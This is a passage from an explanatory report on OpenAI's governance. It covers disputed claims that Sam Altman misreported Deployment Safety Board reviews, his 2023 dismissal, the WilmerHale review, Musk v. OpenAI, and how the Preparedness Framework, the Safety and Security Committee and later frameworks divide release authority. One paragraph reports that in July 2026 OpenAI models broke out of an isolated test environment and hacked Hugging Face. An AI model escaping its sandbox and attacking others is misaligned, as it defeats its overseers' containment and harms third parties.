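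Microsoft's side is harder to establish. Robertson and colleagues reported that its lawyers repeatedly asked witnesses at the trial to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described. Microsoft can't claim the same about the India test, which it ran itself. Its 2023 statement that GPT-4 went through the DSB's process can be true of the public launch even if the India test came before the panel had finished.

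OpenAI's directors had no authority over Microsoft, but Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. A director considering a deal of that size would want to know whether Microsoft had kept to the safety process the two companies shared.

### GPT-4 Turbo, 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. The dispute is about what Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, while the company was preparing to release it.

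In the deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the DSB. Reports of her testimony refer to "a new model", which the New Yorker identifies as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and his account didn't match Altman's. She then made sure the model went to the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

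If Murati is right, GPT-4 Turbo nearly skipped the panel but didn't. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. That is hard to reconcile with Murati's account, although sending a model to the panel doesn't prove that the panel finished its work before the launch. The DSB's records would show whether it did.

Murati's evidence about what Altman told her is first-hand and under oath. Her evidence about what Kwon had told Altman is weaker, because she wasn't necessarily part of that conversation. Kwon might have said something narrower, such as that no law required a review, and Altman might have taken it to mean that the company could skip one. People could also honestly disagree about whether a cheaper version of an approved model needed a new review. But Altman is said to have cited a decision by the lawyers,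 not his own reading of the rules, and a chief executive should be careful about that distinction when a safety review depends on it.

Murati's account calls for some caution because she had fallen out with Altman and now runs a rival AI company. But she also testified, Khaleej Times reported, that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they dismissed him. She described her criticism as "completely management related". This makes it less likely that she invented the episode to get rid of him.

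Altman made the statement to an executive, so it isn't an example of him misleading the board. The three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, heard about it from Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director. In sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said he had discussed his concerns with them. One or all of them then asked him for supporting screenshots. He put these into a memo with a section called "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", and sent it to them but not to Altman.

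All the screenshots in that section came from Murati. Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, used this to question how much Sutskever knew. Sutskever conceded that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. She also asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. Sutskever replied that he had thought he knew at the time, but only second-hand. He had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", though he said he had learned no new facts that changed his view.

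The independent directors could have called Kwon. Sutskever didn't recall discussing with them whether to speak to the people named in the memo, and said it hadn't occurred to him to do so. The screenshots may have included Kwon's own messages, which would have made a call less necessary. The directors may also have heard the story from Murati, who reportedly sent the board her own memos. Still, they were considering whether to dismiss a chief executive partly over unreliable statements, and a short conversation with the company's top lawyer would have given them much better evidence about this statement.

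Altman wasn't speaking to the board, but the episode mattered to it because the directors depended on Murati to check what he said. Had she taken his word, the panel might never have reviewed the model, and the directors would have had no finding to ask about. Schizer testified that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely telling others that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe. Murati's account undercuts the idea that the model was released without a review, but supports the idea that Altman falsely said none was required.

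Altman had a chance to answer when he testified in May 2026. Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers confronted him with claims that he was a liar. But the coverage doesn't appear to include a specific reply about Kwon, the legal department or GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's clearest response came when Eddy, questioning Sutskever, challenged how he knew about the episode but didn't offer a different version of it.

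### Was GPT-4 Turbo the model in the India test?

Some press accounts of McCauley's deposition, which the jury watched on 7 May 2026, combine the two episodes. In their version, Altman wrongly said the legal department had told him that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a safety review before its launch in India.

This is probably a mix-up. Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker's reporting dates the India test to 2022, before OpenAI had released the original GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo came out about a year later. Microsoft ran the India test, whereas the argument over GPT-4 Turbo was between executives at OpenAI. The complaints also differ, since McCauley heard about the India test from an employee because Altman hadn't mentioned it, while Murati says Altman gave her a false account of legal advice.

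The sworn evidence also links the legal advice to GPT-4 Turbo. When Eddy asked Sutskever about "the Turbo matter" and the memo's section on Kwon and the DSB, neither of them mentioned India. Piedmont Exedra's report of McCauley's testimony doesn't mention a launch in India either. It quotes her more general statement that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

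The source of the mistake is less clear. McCauley may have described the two episodes one after the other, and a reporter may have merged them. Or she may have confused them herself, since she was recalling events from several years earlier and, according to Piedmont Exedra, seemed nervous and at times halting. The full deposition would show which. It could also show that she meant a separate Indian launch of GPT-4 Turbo, but no other account describes one.

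The better evidence supports two allegations against Altman: that he didn't tell the board about Microsoft's test, and that a year later he misreported the lawyers' view of GPT-4 Turbo to Murati, who sent the model to the panel anyway. Both are narrower than the combined version, in which he made a false claim about legal advice to get a model released in India without a review.

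## How have the disputed statements been judged?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, about a year after he allegedly told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three GPT-4 features. In its public statement, the board said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023). The board gave no examples, and people have argued since then about how much the disputes over safety review contributed to his dismissal.

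### "Consistently candid"

A chief executive can fail to be candid with the board by saying something false or by leaving something out. Altman's alleged statement about the GPT-4 features would be a falsehood. His alleged failures to tell the board about the ChatGPT launch and Microsoft's test in India would be omissions. The GPT-4 Turbo episode fits this description less well, since Altman was talking to Mira Murati and not to the board.

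The word "consistently" suggests that the directors were complaining about a habit, and so do the dates. The features, ChatGPT and the India test all date from 2022. The directors knew about ChatGPT almost at once and kept Altman for another year, though it isn't clear when they learned about the features or the India test. Former directors testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI attributed his removal to a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The safety-review disputes were probably part of that pattern, but there is no good evidence that the board would have removed him over any one of them.

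### Sutskever's memos

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, gave the independent directors much of their evidence. He testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal. According to thezvi's summary of the New Yorker investigation, he assembled seventy pages of Slack messages to show why neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, the company's president, should be running OpenAI. He sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman.

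Safety review was only one of Sutskever's subjects. The New Yorker, in a passage quoted by thezvi, lists some of the complaints in his memos and in notes kept by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI in 2020. Altman allegedly offered the same job to two people, told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream, and dissembled about safety requirements. The reporters found no "smoking gun" in either collection and thought each incident might, on its own, "be greeted with a shrug".

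The memo's section on the DSB was about GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever conceded under oath that he knew about this matter only second-hand. It isn't clear whether the memos also covered the three GPT-4 features.

Sutskever concluded that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". So he saw dishonesty as a safety problem even when the incident was about a job offer or a live stream. This makes it hard to sort the board's reasons into "safety" and "management", although much of the later argument depends on that distinction.

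Days after the dismissal, which nearly broke up the company, Sutskever said he regretted his part in it. Expressing regret is not the same as withdrawing the allegations behind the decision, and he didn't withdraw the one about GPT-4 Turbo in his 2025 deposition.

### Why the former directors wouldn't keep him

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, defended the decision in The Economist in May 2024. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) quotes them on the board's duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission". Toner said on the TED AI Show that month that the chief executive is a board's "main source of information about the company", and that not trusting his word is "totally impossible", as quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024).

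Suppose a chief executive gives the directors forty assurances in a year, and two are wrong. The directors don't know which two, so they have to check all forty, mostly by asking people who work for the chief executive. Checking those assurances also doesn't reveal what the directors weren't told. Toner could ask for documentation on the GPT-4 features because Altman had made a claim about them, but nobody could have asked about a test in India they had never heard of.

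On this argument, the directors could justify dismissing Altman because they could no longer rely on what he told them. They didn't need to show that he had lied about the features, that the features were dangerous, or that any single statement was bad enough to justify dismissal. Someone who is often careless about what a panel has approved leaves a board in much the same position as someone who lies about it.

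McCauley's deposition is another reason to think the problem was growing. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. The directors were also hearing that others at the company were "copying" the dishonest behaviour. If so, the board's other sources of information were also becoming less reliable, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to "get a lot higher".

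The directors put the accusation to Altman only after they had dismissed him. People on a call with him told the New Yorker that the board pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and that he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he doesn't recall this. Even if he said it, he may have been expressing exasperation rather than admitting anything.

The strength of this argument depends on how often Altman's assurances were wrong. The figure of two in forty is invented, and no outsider knows the real one. The public record contains a handful of incidents concerning safety review, and nobody has counted the times he reported a panel's decision correctly. The directors didn't ask for his side before they acted. Toner said they kept their plans secret because they feared Altman. That may also be why they didn't check the GPT-4 Turbo story with Jason Kwon, the head of legal,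 who might have told him.

### The case for Altman

Murati, whom Altman allegedly misinformed about GPT-4 Turbo, is the most awkward witness for the former directors. She testified that her criticism of him was "completely management related". When the board made her interim chief executive, she moved to rehire him. If she didn't think he should go, it is fair to ask why the directors gave so much weight to a story they had heard from her or through Sutskever.

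Part of the answer is that she could check with the lawyers and send the model to the panel herself, whereas a director might never have known there was anything to ask. She may also have thought that he was unreliable but that losing him would be worse, because the company was collapsing. She told the court that he had "undermined" her and didn't always tell the truth.

Brockman quit in protest at Altman's dismissal, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." The revolt showed how much the staff wanted Altman back, but most of them could not have known what he had told the board. Marcus argues in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the episode reflects well on the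 former directors, who gave up control rather than let the company dissolve.

Toner and McCauley left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became its chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. In May 2024 Taylor and Summers answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist. Taylor and Summers agreed that AI needs effective regulation but rejected the claims about Altman, whom they called "highly forthcoming", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024).

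Taylor and Summers knew Altman as directors, so their opinion has some weight, but it covers only the months after his return. He had just lost his job for a lack of candour and had every reason to be careful with the next board, so his conduct in 2024 is weak evidence of what he told a different board in 2022. The outside review of the dismissal gave Taylor and Summers a better argument. By their account, the law firm WilmerHale had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr. Altman’s replacement".

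Altman defended himself under oath on 12 May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, opened his cross-examination with "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman answered, "I believe so." When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that." Molo's side cited the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner against him, Axios reported, and Altman said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Almost any witness would give these answers, honest or not, and they don't address what he thought the DSB had approved.

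### The WilmerHale review

Ronan Farrow, a New Yorker reporter, says the departing directors had demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving. Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw it. OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December that the two had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. The firm's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

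Both sides can find support in WilmerHale's review. It found that the former board had acted within its "broad discretion" and had accurately described its reasons in the statement about candour. Taylor also told reporters that the review had concluded the board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), though the phrase isn't in OpenAI's written summary. In Altman's favour, WilmerHale found that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had rushed, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to address their concerns.

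WilmerHale found that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" and attributed it to a loss of trust. This finding is about the directors' motives, so it does not reject the complaints about safety review. A director could think GPT-4 was safe and still stop trusting a chief executive who had wrongly told her that a panel had approved its features.

The other findings are narrow in the same way. Conduct that doesn't require a board to dismiss someone may still justify dismissal. WilmerHale's confirmation that the directors had stated their real reasons doesn't mean it found that Altman had misled them. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention the DSB, GPT-4, ChatGPT or India. The lawyers examined the "management and governance issues" that had come to the former board's attention, which should have included Sutskever's section on the DSB. They may well have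 reached a view on whether Altman told the truth about the DSB, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

Accounts differ on how widely the lawyers looked. OpenAI says its committee gave them the resources and authority for a "comprehensive review". thezvi takes the New Yorker's reporting to show that the inquiry stuck to specific potential crimes and looked for a way to "acquit" Altman. That is a hostile commentator's paraphrase, and it doesn't fit very well with the published findings, which are about trust and procedure. But those findings are too general to show how closely the lawyers examined any particular statement.

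OODA Loop wrote at the time that the lawyers had "submitted their report", but according to Farrow they gave only oral briefings. He contrasts this with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to hundreds of published pages. There can be ordinary reasons not to write findings down, such as the risk that an opponent in a lawsuit will demand the document. But without a written report, nobody can compare OpenAI's summary with what the lawyers found, and a director who joins later can't read the findings.

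It is also unclear which directors heard the briefings. Altman told the New Yorker he believed that everyone who joined the board after his reinstatement had received them. An unnamed person "with direct knowledge of the situation" called this "an absolute, outright lie". Since Altman was describing what he believed, he could be wrong without lying. OpenAI's summary confirms only that WilmerHale briefed the committee (Taylor and Summers) several times. The full board then acted on the committee's recommendation and the "record developed by WilmerHale". OpenAI announced three more directors on the same day as the result, and the summary doesn't say whether they had heard the findings.

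Boards often leave an investigation to a committee. But if the unnamed source is right, some of OpenAI's directors again relied on someone else's account of a finding they couldn't read, this time about whether the chief executive could be trusted. Some directors told the New Yorker that doubts about the review's integrity could create "a need for another investigation".

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Several of the people involved testified under oath at the trial, and Musk's side called an expert, the law professor David Schizer, to testify about what a nonprofit's board should expect. He told the jury that directors may properly dismiss a chief executive if they decide he isn't advancing the mission.

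Schizer based his opinions about Altman on facts that Molo asked him to assume. One was that GPT-4 Turbo had skipped its safety review, which Murati's sworn account contradicts. On that assumption, Schizer said a board shouldn't tolerate such conduct, because safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission.

Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, attacked Schizer for knowing nothing about AI technology. Schizer answered that he didn't need that knowledge to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities, which seems right. His testimony was weaker in its reliance on assumed facts.

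With so much resting on testimony, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they didn't have to say whom they believed about the board. The jury was advisory and its verdict didn't bind the judge, but she accepted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, as reported in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

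The jurors first had to decide whether the time limit had run out. They found that it had, so under the verdict form's instructions they were to skip the questions of whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and whether the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves. The cut-off dates were in August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). All fall before ChatGPT's launch and before Altman's alleged statement about the GPT-4 features.

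As of October 2026, no court has decided whether Altman misled OpenAI's board about safety approvals. Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever have given sworn accounts, but no judge or jury has accepted or rejected their testimony on this point.

An appeal is unlikely to settle the dispute. Musk announced one straight after the verdict. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the later proceedings, says that he had not yet filed a notice of appeal, although some headlines reported that the appeal was already under way. On 19 May he had asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he lost, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ends, but she had not granted it. His company xAI has brought an appeal against OpenAI in a different case, about trade secrets.

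If Musk appeals, he will first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for that finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The claims still before her are mainly about competition, such as whether OpenAI and Microsoft unlawfully shut out rivals. OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk and xAI are also pending. She has appointed a mediator, so the parties may settle the whole case without another trial.

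## Who can approve or stop a release at OpenAI today?

Since the disputes of 2022 and 2023, OpenAI has written down who decides on a release. The chief executive approves it on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt it, and the full board can reverse the chief executive's decision. OpenAI set out these powers over three years in several documents, which explain who makes the final decision much more clearly than what managers must tell the directors and when.

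### The first Preparedness Framework, December 2023

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, a month after the board dismissed Altman (OpenAI, 2023). Under it, a Preparedness team tested models for four kinds of risk: hacking, persuasion, acting without human help, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The team scored each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without the model's safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that score was high or lower.

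The framework also created the SAG. Leadership appointed its members after consulting the board, and made the final decisions. As in the current version, leadership could decide without the SAG, and the board could reverse leadership's decisions.

The Preparedness team was supposed to send a monthly report to the SAG, leadership and the board. After the SAG assessed a case, its chair would forward it to leadership with possible next steps and the reasons for them, and share it with the board. The directors could also ask for an independent audit of the test scores.

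If these rules had applied during the dispute over the three GPT-4 features, the directors would have received the panel's conclusions from its own chair, so they could easily have spotted a wrong statement. They would have received them at about the same time as leadership, and so probably before the launch. But the rules left managers some room to tell the board less. The board was entitled only to "appropriate documentation", leadership could change how often the monthly report came out, and there might be no recommendation to share if leadership acted without the SAG.

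### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to give "clearer operational guidance" on how it would evaluate, govern and disclose its safeguards. But the new version is vaguer than the old one about the board's role.

OpenAI has dropped the monthly report and the promise to give directors documents without waiting for a request. The SAG sends its recommendations to leadership, which can accept or reject them, and the framework no longer mentions sending the board a copy. Leadership doesn't have to consult the board about the SAG's members. OpenAI also removed the board's explicit right to request an audit. It kept the sentence that promises directors "visibility into processes" and lets them require reports, but that sentence now refers to the SSC.

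The directors used to receive the panel's findings, but under the framework they only have a right to ask for them. That right would not have helped with Microsoft's test in India, because they hadn't heard of the test.

OpenAI's change log for the new version has twelve entries. One is about clarifying the governance process, but none mentions the lost reports. The log covers only "key changes", so OpenAI may have considered the loss of these reports minor, or it may have moved the reports into internal rules for the SSC.

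The standard for a release also changed. A model with High capability now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under the old method, OpenAI ran the capability tests again on the model with its safeguards on. It called this method "flawed" and wanted to assess each safeguard more thoroughly, which is a decent reason for the change. But directors could compare a score with a limit, and most lack the expertise to decide what is "sufficient". They now depend more on the SAG's judgement, and the framework gives them less access to it.

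OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It has to confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The framework doesn't require managers to tell the SSC first, so a director could learn of the decision from the public acknowledgement.

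Record-keeping looks better than it did in 2022. OpenAI promises to document the reports the SAG receives and the SAG's decision and reasoning. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. Employees can also report suspected violations of the policy. If the dispute over the GPT-4 features arose now, there should be a record of what the panel had decided.

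The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, urges OpenAI to stop letting leadership override the SAG. That would turn the SAG's recommendation into an approval, like the one the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) gave. On its own, the change might achieve less than it seems to, because leadership would still appoint the SAG's members and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The chief executive could respond to a strict chair by appointing a more agreeable one next time.

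### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and recommend changes to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to review processes that he ran. He knew them well, which may have been useful, but his membership made the committee a poor check on him.

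In September 2024 OpenAI turned the SSC into a permanent oversight committee that no longer included Altman. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed on, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency, joined them. OpenAI said its leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also get regular reports on technical assessments of models and on monitoring after release. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

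If these promises still hold, they fill much of the gap in the 2025 framework. The directors can delay a release only if they hear about it beforehand, so OpenAI presumably meant to brief them before the launch. But OpenAI didn't include the briefings in the framework seven months later, and its announcement didn't define a "major" release. Managers could honestly think that a new feature, or a cheaper version of an existing model, such as GPT-4 Turbo, was too minor for a briefing.

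### The terms agreed with Delaware and California

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it in effect needed the consent of two attorneys general who oversee charities: Kathleen Jennings in Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and Rob Bonta in California, where it has its headquarters. Jennings set out her conditions in a statement of no objection, and Bonta set out his in a memorandum of understanding with the company.

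The 2025 terms confirmed that the SSC can require extra safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee can therefore act even if the SAG was satisfied, and it doesn't have to show that managers broke a rule. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement had said the committee would exercise a power to delay releases along with the full board, but the 2025 terms give the power to halt a release to the committee itself.

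The SSC belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, not to the company's own board. At the time of the restructuring, however, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board, and the terms gave OpenAI a year to have at least one more such director. Altman and the three SSC members other than Kolter sat on both boards.

Most of the SSC's members are also directors of the company, so they should hear about its plans in that role. But when they consider halting a release, they may be judging a launch they backed as directors, perhaps after months of hearing how much money it would bring in. The attorneys general tried to address this conflict by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. That duty would be hard to enforce because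 nobody can see what a director privately considered.

Kolter's role is more clearly separate from the company's board. As chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), he can't join that board, but he can attend its meetings and see the information it receives. He can therefore learn about a release without waiting for a special briefing, though this won't help him much if managers don't tell the company's board either.

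The restructuring also made it unclear which board "the Board" refers to in the Preparedness Framework, which lets the Board reverse decisions. When OpenAI wrote the framework six months earlier, the term referred to the nonprofit's board. It now most likely refers to the Foundation's board, because the SSC is a committee of that board and the Foundation appoints the company's directors. OpenAI hasn't updated the framework to clarify this.

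The power to halt a release also can't prevent harm that a model causes before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to strengthen its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) reported that Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight". No court has ruled on the allegation. The 2025 terms let the SSC oversee how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so the committee could have demanded a safer test environment, but it would have had to know that the existing one was weak.

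### The Frontier Governance Framework and a third board

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the new framework supplements the old one. The new framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

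The most useful addition is OpenAI's promise to record why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make that reasoning no longer true. Suppose the case for releasing Heron, the imaginary model that is good at hacking, relies on a monitor that catches misuse. The written justification should explain that the case fails once attackers learn to evade the monitor. A director who reads it would know to ask six months later whether they have.

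OpenAI doesn't say who signs the justification or whether the SSC receives it. The SAG's recommendations and outside experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate". That phrase may apply only to the experts, but if it also covers the SAG's recommendations, OpenAI could write a justification without them.

Under the Frontier Governance Framework, a third board also oversees these risks for EU purposes. It is the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for providing the models in the EU. OpenAI doesn't explain whether this board could stop a release in Europe, or what would happen if it and the SSC disagreed.

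The SSC and the Irish board both have a clear right to see material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI has promised to present to them "for oversight." OpenAI has also promised to publish the changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of an update. It isn't clear whether the directors see a change before it takes effect. The framework contains no similar promise to show them the report on a particular model.

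OpenAI has published a procedure for reporting safety incidents to a regulator, but it has not published one for telling its directors, or promised to tell them. When something goes wrong, staff assess how serious it is, notify "appropriate internal teams" and report to the authorities if the law requires it. The SSC may well hear about serious incidents anyway.

### The promised rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it first described in 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) called it a rewrite of the "whole thing". When OpenAI rated its model Astra as Critical for hacking on 1 September, it still linked to its April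 2025 announcement of the framework. It didn't appear to have published a new version by mid-November.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The existing version has no worked-out standard for safeguards at that level, and it requires the company to halt further development until it has specified one. OpenAI may have done so in its September post on Astra, which has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. Anyone who wants to know the current rules, including a director, still has to piece them together from an old framework and newer posts.

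OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September on safety documentation for training don't require a safety case for a release. They cover only reinforcement learning, not use by employees or release to the public, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. In the guidelines, OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

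By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had "introduced" and said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This sounds firmer than an aspiration, but it could mean either that every major training run now needs a finished safety case or only that teams have begun writing documents that may eventually qualify as one.

OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a model quickly. The September guidelines recommend an alert that calls a person on duty and automatically pauses a training run before it causes harm. The November post describes a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research work within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. No committee of directors could act that fast, so it makes sense to leave these decisions to staff. The directors' job is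 to find out afterwards why the work had to be stopped and whether the model should go any further.

In the November post, OpenAI wrote that its decisions to move a model from one stage to the next "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. This is a weaker commitment than the one in the Preparedness Framework, under which the SAG assesses every release that the framework covers.

The wording may just be loose. The sentence covers research and employees' use as well as releases, and staff probably make many small research decisions that don't need a panel. OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the Preparedness Framework, so the SAG's role in releases should still be mandatory. But if OpenAI used the same wording in the rewritten framework, the SAG's review of a release would become optional.

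### Heron under the current rules

Suppose the SAG rates Heron as High for hacking and the company wants to release it. The table combines the two frameworks with OpenAI's promises of September 2024 and its posts from autumn 2026.

| Step | Who decides | What staff write down | What reaches the SSC, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training | OpenAI, which may consult the SAG | Safety documentation, ideally a safety case | The SSC may oversee the decision, but OpenAI gives no timing |
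| Let employees use Heron | OpenAI, after a safety review. The SAG assesses Heron if the Preparedness Framework covers this use | A Capabilities Report, if the framework applies | The SSC may oversee the decision, but OpenAI gives no timing |
| Rate Heron's capabilities | The SAG | The Capabilities Report, and the SAG's decision and reasoning | Nothing automatic under the framework. The SSC can ask |
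| Judge the safeguards | The SAG, which makes a recommendation | The Safeguards Report, and the SAG's decision and reasoning | Nothing automatic under the framework. The SSC can ask |
| Release Heron | The chief executive or someone he designates | A justification for accepting the remaining risk | A briefing on the safety evaluations if the release is "major", presumably before the launch |
| Publish the results | OpenAI | The system card | The published card, at launch |
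| Keep Heron available | Management, unless the SSC or the board intervenes | Monitoring results and any updates to the model report | Reports on monitoring, after the release |

Because Heron is rated High, OpenAI must protect it against theft while still developing it. Before many employees use the model, the company must also have safeguards in case it acts against their wishes. The SAG may therefore make its most important judgement months before a release. Unless the directors ask earlier, the first report they are clearly due is the briefing before the launch, when managers may already have promised customers a date.

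The evidence may be fairly good by then, since the SAG can ask independent experts for opinions and the four outside groups named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* may also have evaluated the model. But the 2024 promise was that leadership would brief the directors on the safety evaluations, so they could get an accurate account of Heron's test results without learning what the SAG recommended.

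That would matter most if the chief executive disagreed with the SAG. If the SAG recommended limiting Heron's code feature to identified business customers, the chief executive could still release it to everyone on Tuesday. Staff would have recorded the SAG's recommendation, and OpenAI would have to publish reasons for the release. But neither framework requires him to reply to the SAG in writing, tell the SSC that he has rejected the SAG's advice, or wait for the directors to respond.

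A director might still find out if a worried employee asked for the summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, saw that it didn't match the launch plan and reported a possible violation. But the employee would have to notice the mismatch in time, and launching against the group's recommendation wouldn't actually be a violation.

If the SSC does hear on Monday, it can halt the release, but OpenAI's frameworks don't explain how many committee members must agree, whether Kolter could act alone in an emergency, or whether managers have to hold the launch while the committee decides. If the committee doesn't hear until Wednesday, customers will already have had the feature for a day.

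It is also unclear whether Microsoft still has a say. Neither current framework mentions the DSB, the joint panel that had to approve GPT-4. OpenAI may have let it lapse, or the two companies may still run it under a separate agreement. If the DSB still approves releases above a certain capability level, Heron would need its approval as well, and the chief executive couldn't release the model alone.

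## How has OpenAI's review worked in practice since 2024?

OpenAI first applied its Preparedness Framework to a major launch in May 2024, less than five months after publishing it. The model was GPT-4o, which handles speech and images as well as text. By 2026 the company was writing down much more about its reviews, but there is still very little public evidence about what its directors knew.

### GPT-4o in one week

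OpenAI's leaders set the launch date for GPT-4o before its safety staff had tested it. The staff then had one week for the tests, according to a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal republished. OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. Three people familiar with the matter, speaking anonymously, told the Post that some of the safety team felt pressured to hurry. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

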